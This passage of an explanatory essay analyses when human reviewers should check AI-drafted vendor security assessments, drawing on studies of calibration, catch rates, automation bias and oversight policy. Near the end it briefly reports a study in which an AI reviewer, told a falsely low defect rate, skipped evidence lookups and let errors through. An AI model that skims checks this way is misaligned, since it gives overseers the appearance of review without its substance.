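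Chow's version treats a rejected case as finished, with a known penalty, because someone else will handle it. *Learning with Rejection* gives the example of an automated phone system that passes a call to a customer representative, who can ask what the caller wants and will usually get it right. However, an assessor looking for one row in a long audit report may miss it, so the rule here includes d.

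The rule also depends on a good estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds also suit vendor reviews because a wrong "met" and a wrong "not met" occur at different rates and do different kinds of harm. An employer that uses one overall error rate will check too many answers of one kind and too few of the other.

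Checking only the controls that the tool flags misses every false pass, however careful the assessor is, because the assessor never opens the controls that the tool passed. In Roman and colleagues' test, this approach would mean opening 89 controls at a cost of $1,335. It would clear 17 or 18 of the 25 false alarms but leave all 11 false passes in place.

### How small errors add up

Low error rates per answer can still make an error in a whole questionnaire very likely. If each of n answers is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

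1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the payroll provider's 170-question questionnaire has about an 82% chance of containing at least one error. To have a 95% chance of sending a questionnaire with no errors, the provider would need an error rate of about 0.03%, or one answer in 3,300.

If each wrong answer does separate damage, the cost rule already covers the case because the losses simply add. The calculation changes when one wrong answer is enough to spoil the whole document, as when an insurer rescinds a policy over a single misstatement. Suppose the provider would lose $10,000 if the questionnaire contained any errors, however many. Checking all 170 answers at a 70% catch rate costs $2,550 and lowers the chance of at least one error from 82% to 40%. That prevents an average loss of about $4,200, so the check is worth doing, although two in five questionnaires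 would still go out with an error.

A partial check is worse value when the loss is all-or-nothing. Checking just one answer prevents only about $13 of expected loss, which is less than the check costs, because the other 169 answers will probably contain an error anyway. Once the respondent has checked the other 169, checking the last one prevents about $42. A provider facing this kind of loss should be wary of stopping partway through and look for ways to lower p before the review starts.

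### What can stand in for p

An average error rate doesn't distinguish between drafts of the same type. If reviewers knew which drafts were doubtful, they could read only those and let the others through, which would save a lot of work. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Trust but Verify* (2026) traces it to the reject option and describes the aim as a low error rate on the answers the system keeps.

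It can work well. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test with 1,218 prompts in which the model got 7.31% of the answers wrong. Among the 80% of answers in which the model had most confidence, only 2.56% were wrong. The published rates give the number of errors in each group, and the assumptions above ($15 a check, 70% caught) turn them into thresholds:

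| Answers | Number | Wrong | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,218 | 89 (7.3%) | $293 |
| Most confident 80% | 975 | 25 (2.6%) | $836 |
| Least confident 20% | 243 | 64 (26%) | $81 |

If an error would cost $400, a company without the confidence signal should check all 1,218 answers, while a company with it should check 243 and use the rest without review. The most confident 35% (427 answers) contained no errors, though that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%.

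"Calibrated" in that title means that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Most tools that print a percentage beside a draft give no evidence that it is calibrated. They ask the model to state its own confidence in words or numbers, and the results are much weaker.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems' stated confidence on a task quite similar to a vendor review. Sixteen systems, including several from 2026, read patients' records and answered 750 audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They had to find the evidence, apply a medical standard, cite their sources and say how confident they were. The systems were right between 66% and 76% of the time on the half of the cases used to set thresholds.

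The researchers measured the confidence signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. The sixteen systems scored between 0.563 and 0.711. Even among the half of each system's answers with the highest confidence, 16% to 26% were wrong. At a 16% error rate, an employer could not leave drafts like these unread if a mistake would cost it more than $131.

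Accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the confidence signal (a correlation of −0.12), so buying a more accurate tool doesn't guarantee better routing of cases to reviewers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate (72.8% and 72.5%), but to make the combined system of machine and reviewers reliable in at least 76% of cases, a company would have to send people 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only usable threshold sent every case to a person.

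Nobody in the study reviewed any cases, so these review rates assume that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. Chatrath and colleagues state this assumption and report how inaccurate reviewers could be before each threshold failed. They chose each threshold on one half of the cases and tested it on the other half. With no safety margin, 46% of the thresholds that met the target on the first half also met it on the second, compared with 95% when the researchers aimed five percentage points above the target.

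Other recent work helps explain why stated confidence is such an imprecise signal. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same texts on thirteen measures. About 30% of the scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80, and more than 80% came with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.95. For climate risk and political risk, the models were most confident when they gave a score of zero. A vendor review tool with the same pattern would be most confident when it found nothing wrong, and those verdicts include the false passes. Similarly, the confidence of the small models that Negi and colleagues tested depended on the verdict rather than on how likely it was to be right.

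The wording of the question can also affect the confidence a model reports. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a follow-up test on 1,260 responses, in which researchers asked each model for its confidence both as a percentage and as a category. In 331 cases, the model answered "N/A" for the percentage but picked a category. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a threshold set under one prompt may not hold under another. If the seller rewrites the prompt, a 90% cut-off that a customer has tested could therefore stop being useful, and the customer would see no sign of the change on the screen.

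#### Agreement between answers

Another option is to obtain several answers to the same question and use a draft only if they agree. What matters most is where the extra answers come from. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, compared the options with eight models on 6,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and multiple-choice tests. Each model first gave the answer it would commit to, and the software then looked for disagreement:

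| Signal | Answers needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 1 | 0.663 |
| A second answer from the same model, with added randomness | 2 | 0.754 |
| A second answer from the same model, with a different prompt | 2 | 0.787 |
| A second answer from another company's model | 2 | 0.819 |
| Different prompt and different model | 3 | 0.852 |
| Spread of ten random answers from the same model | 10 | 0.829 |

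Three answers produced in different ways did better than ten from the same model and cost less than a third as much. The prompt variations were simple, such as listing multiple-choice options in reverse order. Chejarla's explanation is that a model tends to make the same mistakes each time it answers.

When the software acted only on full agreement, it handled 70% of the questions without a person but still acted on 16% of the errors. Since the models were right about 76% of the time on average, roughly 5% of the answers it acted on were wrong. That is much lower than the models' average error rate of 24%, but the threshold is still about $400.

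The gain might be smaller in a vendor review, because the questions in this test needed no documents, whereas two models that assess a vendor may both read the same misleading passage. The tool would have to search again to reach the answer by a different route, for instance by looking only in the accountant's table of tests. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a framework for assessing software businesses, has a sensible safeguard against this. It scores the quality of the evidence separately from the agreement between runs and caps overall confidence at the lower of the two, so five matching answers based on a poor document still get a low score.

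#### Approved answers and source passages

For a respondent, an exact match with an approved answer is often a better sign that a draft can go unreviewed than any self-assessment by the model. Besides the wording, the question and the product must be the same, a person must have compared the answer with evidence, and the approval must not have expired. A question that a search tool rates as merely similar doesn't qualify, because questions on the same topic can differ in intent and scope, as Nour Eldin and colleagues point out.

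When a match is truly exact, p is mostly the chance that the facts have changed since the approval. Suppose 5% of a vendor's approved answers go out of date each year. An answer confirmed six months ago then has about a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer would cost $5,000, then under the cost rule the answer needs a new check once p exceeds 0.43%, which happens after about a month. One check of the library entry covers every questionnaire that reuses it, so it costs much less than checking the copies.

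Requiring a tool to quote the words that support its answer can also lower p, because ordinary software can then rule out invented quotations by checking that the words appear in the document. A confirmed quotation may be enough to establish which period a SOC 2 report covers, but not to show that staff follow a policy.

Quoting the passage also makes checks cheaper. If an assessor can compare the draft with the quotation in two minutes instead of fifteen, the cost of a check, c, falls from $15 to $2, and the threshold for Roman and colleagues' passes falls from $183 to $24, provided that the catch rate stays the same. The catch rate may fall for missed exceptions, because the quoted passage comes from the same search that missed them.

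### Which tasks need which check

The table applies the rule to common outputs on both sides. "Check a sample" means people regularly examine some of the outputs. Sampling catches few individual errors, but the company can use it to see whether p is still as low as it thought.

| Output | Side | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a customer's questions by department | Respondent | Use unchecked | A colleague will send back a misdirected question |
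| Summary of a vendor's documents for the assessor's own orientation | Assessor | Use unchecked | The assessor will still read the evidence |
| Reminder that a document is missing | Assessor | Use unchecked | An error costs one email |
| Standard answer that exactly matches a current approved one | Respondent | Check a sample | A person has already checked it, but it may be out of date |
| Dates and scope extracted from a low-tier vendor's reports | Assessor | Check a sample | Errors are cheap but could reveal a fault in the search |
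| "Control met" for a low-tier vendor | Assessor | Check a sample | A false pass does limited harm |
| New or adapted answer | Respondent | Check each one | Nobody has compared it with evidence |
| Statement about certifications, incidents or security tests | Respondent | Check each one | Customers rely on it heavily, and the facts can change in a day |
| "Control met" for a top-tier vendor | Assessor | Check each one | p is moderate and L is large |
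| "Control not met", before it becomes a finding | Assessor | Check each one | False alarms are common and delay the contract |
| Risk rating that decides the next step | Assessor | Check each one | A rating just below the cut-off ends the review |
| Exception that lets a vendor start with an unmet control | Assessor | Check each one | The company accepts a known weakness |
| Approval of a lowest-tier vendor under a standing rule | Assessor | Check a sample | The main danger is a vendor in the wrong tier |
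| Any other approval, and every rejection | Assessor | Check each one | The act binds the company and affects the vendor |

The treatment depends on how an output is used, so the same text can move from one row to another. For example, once an assessor pastes her private summary into the risk file, it needs the same check as any other statement there. Assessors can easily overlook this because copying a paragraph doesn't feel like a decision.

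Every rating needs a human check at first, even though there is often no single correct number. Most of the models that Pinto and colleagues tested gave low ratings, so any errors would mostly be ratings that are too low, which nobody questions. A company could switch to checking a sample once it has adjusted the cut-off to match its own assessors' ratings.

### Cases that need a person whatever the arithmetic says

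In some cases the company should have a person check the output without calculating anything.

A human check is most clearly needed where the law requires one, as the GDPR may when a customer rejects a freelance bookkeeper based on an automated score. Someone should also check the answers against the facts before an executive signs a certification for New York's financial regulator, an insurance application or a statement to a government customer. A contract can also require review, for instance if the vendor has promised a customer that its security staff review all answers.

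Some decisions have no correct answer in the documents, so p does not apply to them. Wolters Kluwer gives the examples of a supplier that meets every security requirement but is exposed to unacceptable geopolitical risk, and a supplier with technical weaknesses that the customer accepts because replacing it would be riskier. A tool can gather the facts for such a decision, but someone with authority over the employer's affairs has to choose how much risk the employer wants to carry.

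A person also has to review the draft when the evidence conflicts. If the questionnaire answer is "every quarter" but the accountant's table lists three reviews, a tool that picks one hides the discrepancy, which is the most useful information in the file. A person should also follow up when the draft reports "no evidence found" for any important control.

Finally, a company that has just bought a tool has only the seller's estimate of p, which is based on other documents. Until the company has measured the tool on its own files, it should check every output that is sent outside the company or supports an approval. The corrections will also provide its first estimate of p, as long as reviewers check the passes as well as the failures.

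### Objections to the rule

Companies rarely know L, because the harm from a false pass depends on whether anyone exploits the weakness, and few have records of that. But the rule only requires knowing whether L is above or below a threshold, and a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose the employer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone will misuse an account that the missing access review would have closed, and that the resulting leak would cost $2 million. L is then $2,000. If this estimate could be five times too high or too low, L is between $400 and $10,000. That whole range is above the $183 threshold for a tool with an 11.7% error rate, so the employer should check the draft without further study of L.

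At an error rate of 1%, the $2,143 threshold falls within the range of possible losses, so the estimate affects the decision. The employer should use the average of the possible losses, not the middle guess. If $400, $2,000 and $10,000 are equally likely, the average is about $4,100, which favours checking. Estimates of security losses are usually lopsided, with a few very large possibilities, so a company that uses its "most likely" loss will check too little.

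Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A search that ranks policies above test results will make the same mistake on many controls. If the payroll provider's errors came in blocks of ten answers, with each block having a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 170 answers would fall from 82% to about 16%. The expected number of wrong answers would still be 1.7, because each bad block would contain ten. The cost rule uses averages, so it gives the same result either way if the losses add up, but the bad outcomes are worse when errors come in blocks. A single fault in an assessor's tool could produce false passes at 300 vendors.

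One advantage of correlated errors is that they are easier to find. A reviewer who checks a few answers of each kind and finds one that cites a policy as proof of practice can then search for others with the same fault. When the company finds an error, it should therefore examine the group of answers it came from and stop using that kind of output unchecked until someone knows the cause.

A more serious difficulty is that rare, enormous losses may matter more than all the ordinary ones. The average loss can look acceptable even when there is a small chance of ruin. Chatrath and colleagues' method therefore lets a company add a second limit, such as a maximum probability of a severe event or a cap on the average loss in the worst cases. In a vendor review, the simplest version is a list of outputs that people always check because the company could not absorb the loss if they were wrong.

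A statistical argument also supports such a list. If an error would cost $1 million, leaving the output unchecked is justified only when p is below about one in 47,000. To demonstrate an error rate that low with 95% confidence, a company would have to test about 140,000 outputs, more than any vendor review team has, and find no errors. So for the largest losses, a company cannot realistically collect enough evidence to justify skipping the check under this rule, no matter how good the tool is.

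The opposite worry is that people who must check every answer will check them all poorly. At 15 minutes each, 170 answers take more than 42 hours, which a respondent with a deadline on Friday will not spend. In the test of calibrated confidence above, reviewers who read only the least confident fifth of the 1,218 answers and caught 70% of the errors there would find about 45 of the 89 errors. If they spread the same hours over all the answers, they would have a fifth of the time for each and would need to catch just over half of the errors to do as well. They might manage that with simple facts, but it seems unlikely for a claim that requires finding a table deep in an audit report.

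A company that doesn't have time for every worthwhile check needs to prioritize. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the chance that an answer is wrong by how readily a reviewer could repair it and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of the review. This is close to ranking outputs by p × d × L / c. They tested the formula on 720 answers drawn from financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained planted errors, and there was enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both found about 40% of the wrong answers, the most that 144 reviews could find. But the full formula selected about 102 errors that a reviewer could correct directly from the evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

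That result looks better than it would be for a vendor review. Park and colleagues set the weights for repair and impact by hand, and they gave no credit for withdrawing a wrong answer that nobody could correct. Errors of scope got such a low repair weight that none of the 60 in the test received a review. The remaining errors were also more serious on average, and by the study's own measure the share of severity-weighted error that remained rose from 55% to 67%. An assessor who finds that a tool has described a Type I report as a Type II can strike out the claim and ask the vendor for a better report, without having to repair anything. A company that borrows this formula should therefore define d as the chance that a check stops the error, whether or not the reviewer can supply the right answer.

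## What makes a human check effective

The rule for deciding when to check a draft depends on the catch rate, which the examples so far assume is 70%. Adding an approval step doesn't guarantee that rate or any other. A manager's chance of finding the missing quarter in the payroll provider's file depends on what they can see, what they know and already believe, how much time they have, and what they have the power to do.

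### Five conditions

An approval is a human check rather than just a sign-off when five conditions hold. The table shows the payroll review with each condition removed in turn.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | The payroll review without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | The documents behind the draft, including those the tool didn't cite | The manager sees "control met" and a link to the access policy, but can't open the SOC 2 report |
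| Competence | Enough knowledge to recognise a wrong answer | The manager reads the accountant's clean opinion and doesn't know that exceptions can follow it |
| Time | Enough hours for the number of outputs | The manager knows about the table of tests but has half an hour for 170 answers and never reaches it |
| An open judgement | A view that the tool has not already set | The manager reads "low risk" first, then sees records for three of four reviews and takes the gap for a filing error |
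| Authority | The power to change or stop the output | The manager reports the missing quarter, and payroll goes live on Monday anyway |

In each case, the company's records could show the same name, the same date and the word "approved". To learn which condition failed, an auditor would have to ask what the manager opened and what happened the last time the manager objected.

Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another, because an error gets through if any one step fails. Suppose a manager opens the right page for 80% of the wrong drafts, recognises the problem in 80% of those cases, and stops the output in 80% of the cases recognised. The catch rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

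Human review is often weak at a different step in each of the two companies. A respondent may be unable to block an answer that the sales team wants to send. An assessor can usually refuse to recommend a vendor but has less access to the evidence.

### Approval before use and monitoring afterwards

A person can check each of a tool's outputs before anyone uses it, or look at them later and step in when something seems wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses three common labels for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results.

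Approving drafts before they are used can prevent harm, while monitoring them afterwards mostly limits it. If the employer discovers in June that its tool has been accepting written policies as proof of what vendors actually do since January, it can reopen the files, but the payroll provider will already have held 2,000 people's bank details for months. Similarly, when a respondent monitors answers after sending them, customers may already have relied on those answers.

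Monitoring can reveal patterns that a manager who approves one vendor at a time may never notice, such as that nearly every pass on access control cites only a policy. Approving every item also tends to turn into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends combining the methods according to the stakes, which agrees with the cost rule. Monitoring works only if the company records what the tool retrieved and what people did with it, since a list of ratings wouldn't show the pattern.

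### How many errors people catch

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem that the tool didn't flag (an error of omission). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research behind this distinction. A manager makes the first error by wrongly accepting "control met", and the second by never asking about the untested hosting company because the tool didn't mention it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias persists with newer AI tools, but its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that people skip verification more under mental strain.

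People can also distrust good advice. In experiments described by Illinois CPA Society (2026), experienced auditors assessed an aggressive discount rate proposed by a client's management for a valuation. A specialist always warned them that the rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Gies Business (2026), a business school, reports that auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively gave less weight to the AI-supported advice. An assessor who dismisses a tool's correct "not met" in this way records a false pass.

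#### Checking files against a list of requirements

The experiment closest to a vendor review comes from a court. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment. Court staff then check the company's documents against a list of legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a language-model assistant for this work with the Superior Court of Los Angeles. For each requirement, the assistant gives a recommendation and cites the quotes or tables that support it.

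In a controlled study with 66 law students, assisted reviewers were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than unaided ones. The benefit was largest for requirements that needed a long search through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62%.

Like assessors, the students reviewed a file (about 55 pages on average) from a party that wanted a particular outcome, and compared it with a fixed list. They had more time than court staff do. The averages combine cases where the assistant was right with cases where it was wrong, so they show that the assistant helped but not how many of its mistakes the students caught.

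Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. These results reflect poorly on human review, and tests of vendor review tools lack a comparable human baseline. Even trained annotators with written guidelines and more time sometimes disagreed. Their separate verdicts matched between 88% and 97% of the time on the five requirements that at least one case failed.

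#### Planted errors

Researchers can measure a catch rate directly by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers find. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first on their own and then after seeing a language model's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the model's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 valid planted errors. The participants caught 44% of these errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores.

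Several features of the test favoured the experts. They had already recorded their own ratings, the instructions warned them to verify the assistant's scores, and the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores, keeping only errors that could be detected from the video. But the quality of a teaching video is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a vendor reviewer can check a fact such as whether an accountant's table lists four reviews. The 44% catch rate therefore doesn't predict the rate for vendor reviews, but it is a reason not to assume 70% without testing. At 44%, checking one of the passes in Roman and colleagues' trial pays for itself if an error would cost more than $291, compared with $183 at 70%.

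The model's unaltered scores helped the experts, whose average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This drop may overstate the benefit because the person who set the reference ratings had seen the model's commentary.

#### Trusting a better tool

People may put in less effort when they have a better tool. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from data on people whose ability the OECD had tested, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three tools, and knew how accurate their tool was. The main results cover each recruiter's last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

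| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| Better | about 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the weaker tool, by about ten seconds, but no longer than usual with the better one. The effect on accuracy is less certain. The weaker tool's one-point advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.52), although the evidence for an advantage was stronger on a ten-point measure that included the recruiters' confidence (p = 0.06).

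In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with high-quality AI did 2.1 points better than those with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that the recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those without it.

The recruiters lost much more by rejecting good advice. The better tool was right about 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Even those with the perfect tool overruled it on about 15% of applications. This may be partly because a recruiter can't look up an applicant's mathematical ability. An assessor can look up the access reviews in the accountant's table, so the study is better evidence about effort than about the catch rate in a vendor review.

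#### The average over many experiments

A person and an AI tool working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which covers more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations lower (Hedges' g = −0.23). They did better than the stronger partner when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

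The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI only, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone by an effect size of 0.53, enough to move an average performer above about 70% of unaided people. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

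The tasks also vary so widely, and include so much creative work, that neither average predicts what will happen in a vendor review. The averages do show that adding a person to a good tool doesn't necessarily improve its output. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving the assessor work that the tool does badly, such as judging whether one missing access review matters for payroll. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this pattern may reflect other differences between the experiments.

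#### Rare errors

Good AI drafts create another difficulty, because their errors are rare and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in images resembling luggage scans. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. After many images with nothing to find, people gave up searching sooner.

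Reading an audit report is slower than scanning luggage, so the effect may differ in size. But if only two or three of a tool's 120 passes are wrong, an assessor could open 40 in a row and find no errors. The catch rate may therefore fall as the tool improves, and a company that measured it while errors were common would overestimate it later.

Belief about the error rate can have a similar effect, even on a reviewer that doesn't get tired. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were defective when the true figure was 30%. It looked up no evidence in 29 of 40 reviews, but looked something up every time when given the true figure. By the time values in its instructions, the misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and let through errors counted as 135 minutes. A manager who believes a seller's claim that 98% of passes are correct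 has a similar reason not to open the SOC 2 report.

### What a 30-minute approval can cover

Checking 170 answers at two minutes each takes 5 hours 40 minutes, and two minutes is realistic only if the right passage is already beside the draft. A manager who approves the whole questionnaire in 30 minutes has time for one of these:

| How the manager spends 30 minutes | Answers covered | What fits in the time |
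|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the questionnaire | 170, at under 11 seconds each | Reading the answers, but not the evidence |
| Two minutes an answer | 15, or 9% | Comparing each with a quoted passage |
| Fifteen minutes an answer | 2, or 1% | Searching the audit report for contrary evidence |

Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak evidence that the remaining passes are correct. Suppose three of the tool's 120 passes are wrong and the manager checks 15 at random. About two times out of three, the sample would include none of the wrong passes, so even a perfectly attentive manager would find no errors.

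Half an hour may be enough for a manager's approval if an assessor has already checked all 170 answers and the manager only has to decide whether the company can accept one missing access review. It becomes a problem if the company counts that approval as a second check of every answer.

The Los Angeles court works under similar pressure. Its research attorneys have an estimated four minutes per case, or about four seconds a page, to verify more than a dozen requirements. The estimate is based on caseloads and staff hours. The trained annotators in Worledge and colleagues' study took 14.1 minutes. Haste is a likely reason for the errors in the approved cases, although the audit didn't separate it from other causes.

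Time spent checking also reduces the time a tool saves. Lee put a vendor's work on one questionnaire at 5 to 15 hours. A check of 5 hours 40 minutes would exceed the lower figure and equal 38% of the higher one, before any time for corrections.

Hu, Yao and Lu (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, interviewed 24 people recruited in mid-2024 from fields including law, healthcare and finance. The participants treated all AI outputs as unverified drafts, and one analyst said, "This isn't improving efficiency; it's just adding to my 'auditing' workload." The researchers relied on participants' own accounts and deliberately favoured fields with heavy compliance pressure, so the findings show that careful users experience checking as substantial work, but not how many hours it takes.

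### Whether oversight rules make poor tools look safe

If people catch only some errors, requiring a human check could do harm by persuading a company to accept a tool that it should have rejected. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument about tools such as the risk scores that US judges consult before trial. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. His reasoning runs as follows:

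1. The policies let governments use error-prone algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do this. They follow wrong advice and overrule right advice, and training reduces the problem without removing it.
3. The condition therefore doesn't prevent the harm.
4. It does reassure officials and the public, who might otherwise have demanded a better algorithm or none at all.

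The rule then protects the algorithm more than the people it affects, and leaves the overseer to take the blame. Green's examples include police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. Sellers of vendor review tools can likewise advertise accuracy while pointing to human review as the safeguard.

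The second step is weaker for vendor reviews than for courts. Much of Green's recent evidence concerns predictions, and he argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another offence, but an assessor with the accountant's table open can settle the question about access reviews in a minute. The law students' gains with an assistant that cited its sources are consistent with this difference. Green himself also mentions a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His premise holds up better for risk ratings, which no document can confirm, and for evidence that the tool never retrieved.

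Better design might also raise the catch rate. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, for instance from having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He doubts it would be enough, partly because oversight policies have no clear measure of success. A company can create such a measure by testing its reviewers on errors it already knows about. An employer that finds its managers catch 44% of them can then judge whether the tool and the check together are good enough.

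Green adds that even perfect oversight would make some algorithms seem legitimate when they are unjust no matter how accurate they are, such as those for predictive policing. This objection matters little for software that reads audit reports, but more for software that scores individual freelancers.

The fourth step is based on examples rather than measurements. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court cited human judgement in defence of the algorithm, but the case doesn't show that the court would otherwise have banned it.

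Green finds a contradiction in the same case that does apply to companies. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score, but a score that isn't allowed to change any decision is useless. Similarly, a manager who reassesses every control independently gets little benefit from the tool, while one who relies on it isn't independent. A company has to decide which questions the tool may settle and which the manager must answer alone, because writing "human review" into its procedure doesn't resolve this conflict.

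Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Companies have no equivalent of public approval, but a bank could reasonably ask for the same kind of evidence before it lists human review as a safeguard in its risk file.

### Whether explanations and citations help

Many tools attach reasons or citations so that people can check the drafts. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* cites later work that found explanations help when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.

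An explanation is easier to check when it points to evidence than when it only argues for an answer. A manager can compare a quotation from page 3 of the access policy with its source in seconds, but has nothing to verify in the statement "The provider has a mature access process." Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Their own study compared a complete assistant with no assistant, so it can't isolate the effect of citations. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people, but that comparison is exploratory and doesn't measure how many wrong outputs people caught.

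Even a good citation helps a reviewer catch only some errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes, in discussing legal drafting, that a reviewer can check a false statement against the record but can find an omission only by redoing the work. If a draft wrongly passes a payroll provider because it omits something important, a manager who carefully checks the draft's quotation from the provider's policy will only become more confident in the pass.

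An assessor can redo the work without repeating 170 searches. One who always reads a SOC 2 report's opinion, system description and table of tests, whatever the tool cites, has a chance of finding the missing quarter.

### Whether reviewers lose skill

A company may also lose the skills its reviewers need. An assessor who has read 100 SOC 2 reports knows to check the table of test results before trusting a clean opinion. If a tool writes every first assessment, her successor may see mostly finished drafts and get little practice at finding what they leave out.

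In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters may have been better at noticing when the weaker tool was wrong. Recruiters who reported considerable experience did 3.1 points better with that tool than similar recruiters without one, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points. However, the difference between the two gains is small compared with the uncertainty in each.

There is little direct evidence of skill loss. Green cites older research on automation in which people's skills deteriorated and the work left to them became harder. *Trusting the Tool* mentions a recent finding that fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least learning. Vaccaro and colleagues state that their 2026 estimates don't establish any effect on skill retention. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict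 that automation will lower auditors' motivation and with it their judgement, but their paper only proposes two experiments and has no results. Fieldguide, which has an interest in selling AI to auditors, reports that audit committees are hearing concerns that new auditors may struggle to learn how to challenge an AI's answers.

Some skills, such as copying dates from certificates, can be lost without harm. Respondents have some protection against losing more important skills, because engineers keep running the access reviews whatever tool drafts the answers. Assessors have no such parallel work. Where only one or two people do all the vendor reviews, one resignation could leave nobody who has ever assessed a vendor without the tool.

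## Review designs for vendor assessments

Reviewers catch only some errors and have time to check only some drafts, so a company has to decide how to use its reviewers. It can combine several of the designs below, as the payroll example at the end does. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from other fields, because no published trial appears to have compared review designs in vendor assessments.

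### A library of approved answers

A vendor can do much of its checking before a questionnaire arrives. Its staff keep a library of answers and record, for each answer, the product it covers, the evidence behind it, an expiry date and an owner who knows the control. The drafting tool copies an answer when a new question exactly matches a stored one, and stops using the answer once it expires. This catches outdated answers, and the owner, such as the engineer who runs access reviews, does the checking instead of a respondent with a deadline.

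Vanta's *Managing Your Knowledge Base* documents most of these features in a commercial product. Answers imported from an old questionnaire wait in a queue until someone approves them, owners can get a weekly email about expiring answers, and the software checks for contradictory entries. But answers entered by hand skip the queue, and answers without an owner produce no reminders. Turning on a review schedule doesn't add existing answers to it. The software also announces new versions of policies but not of audit reports, so a payroll provider could keep answering from last year's SOC 2 report.

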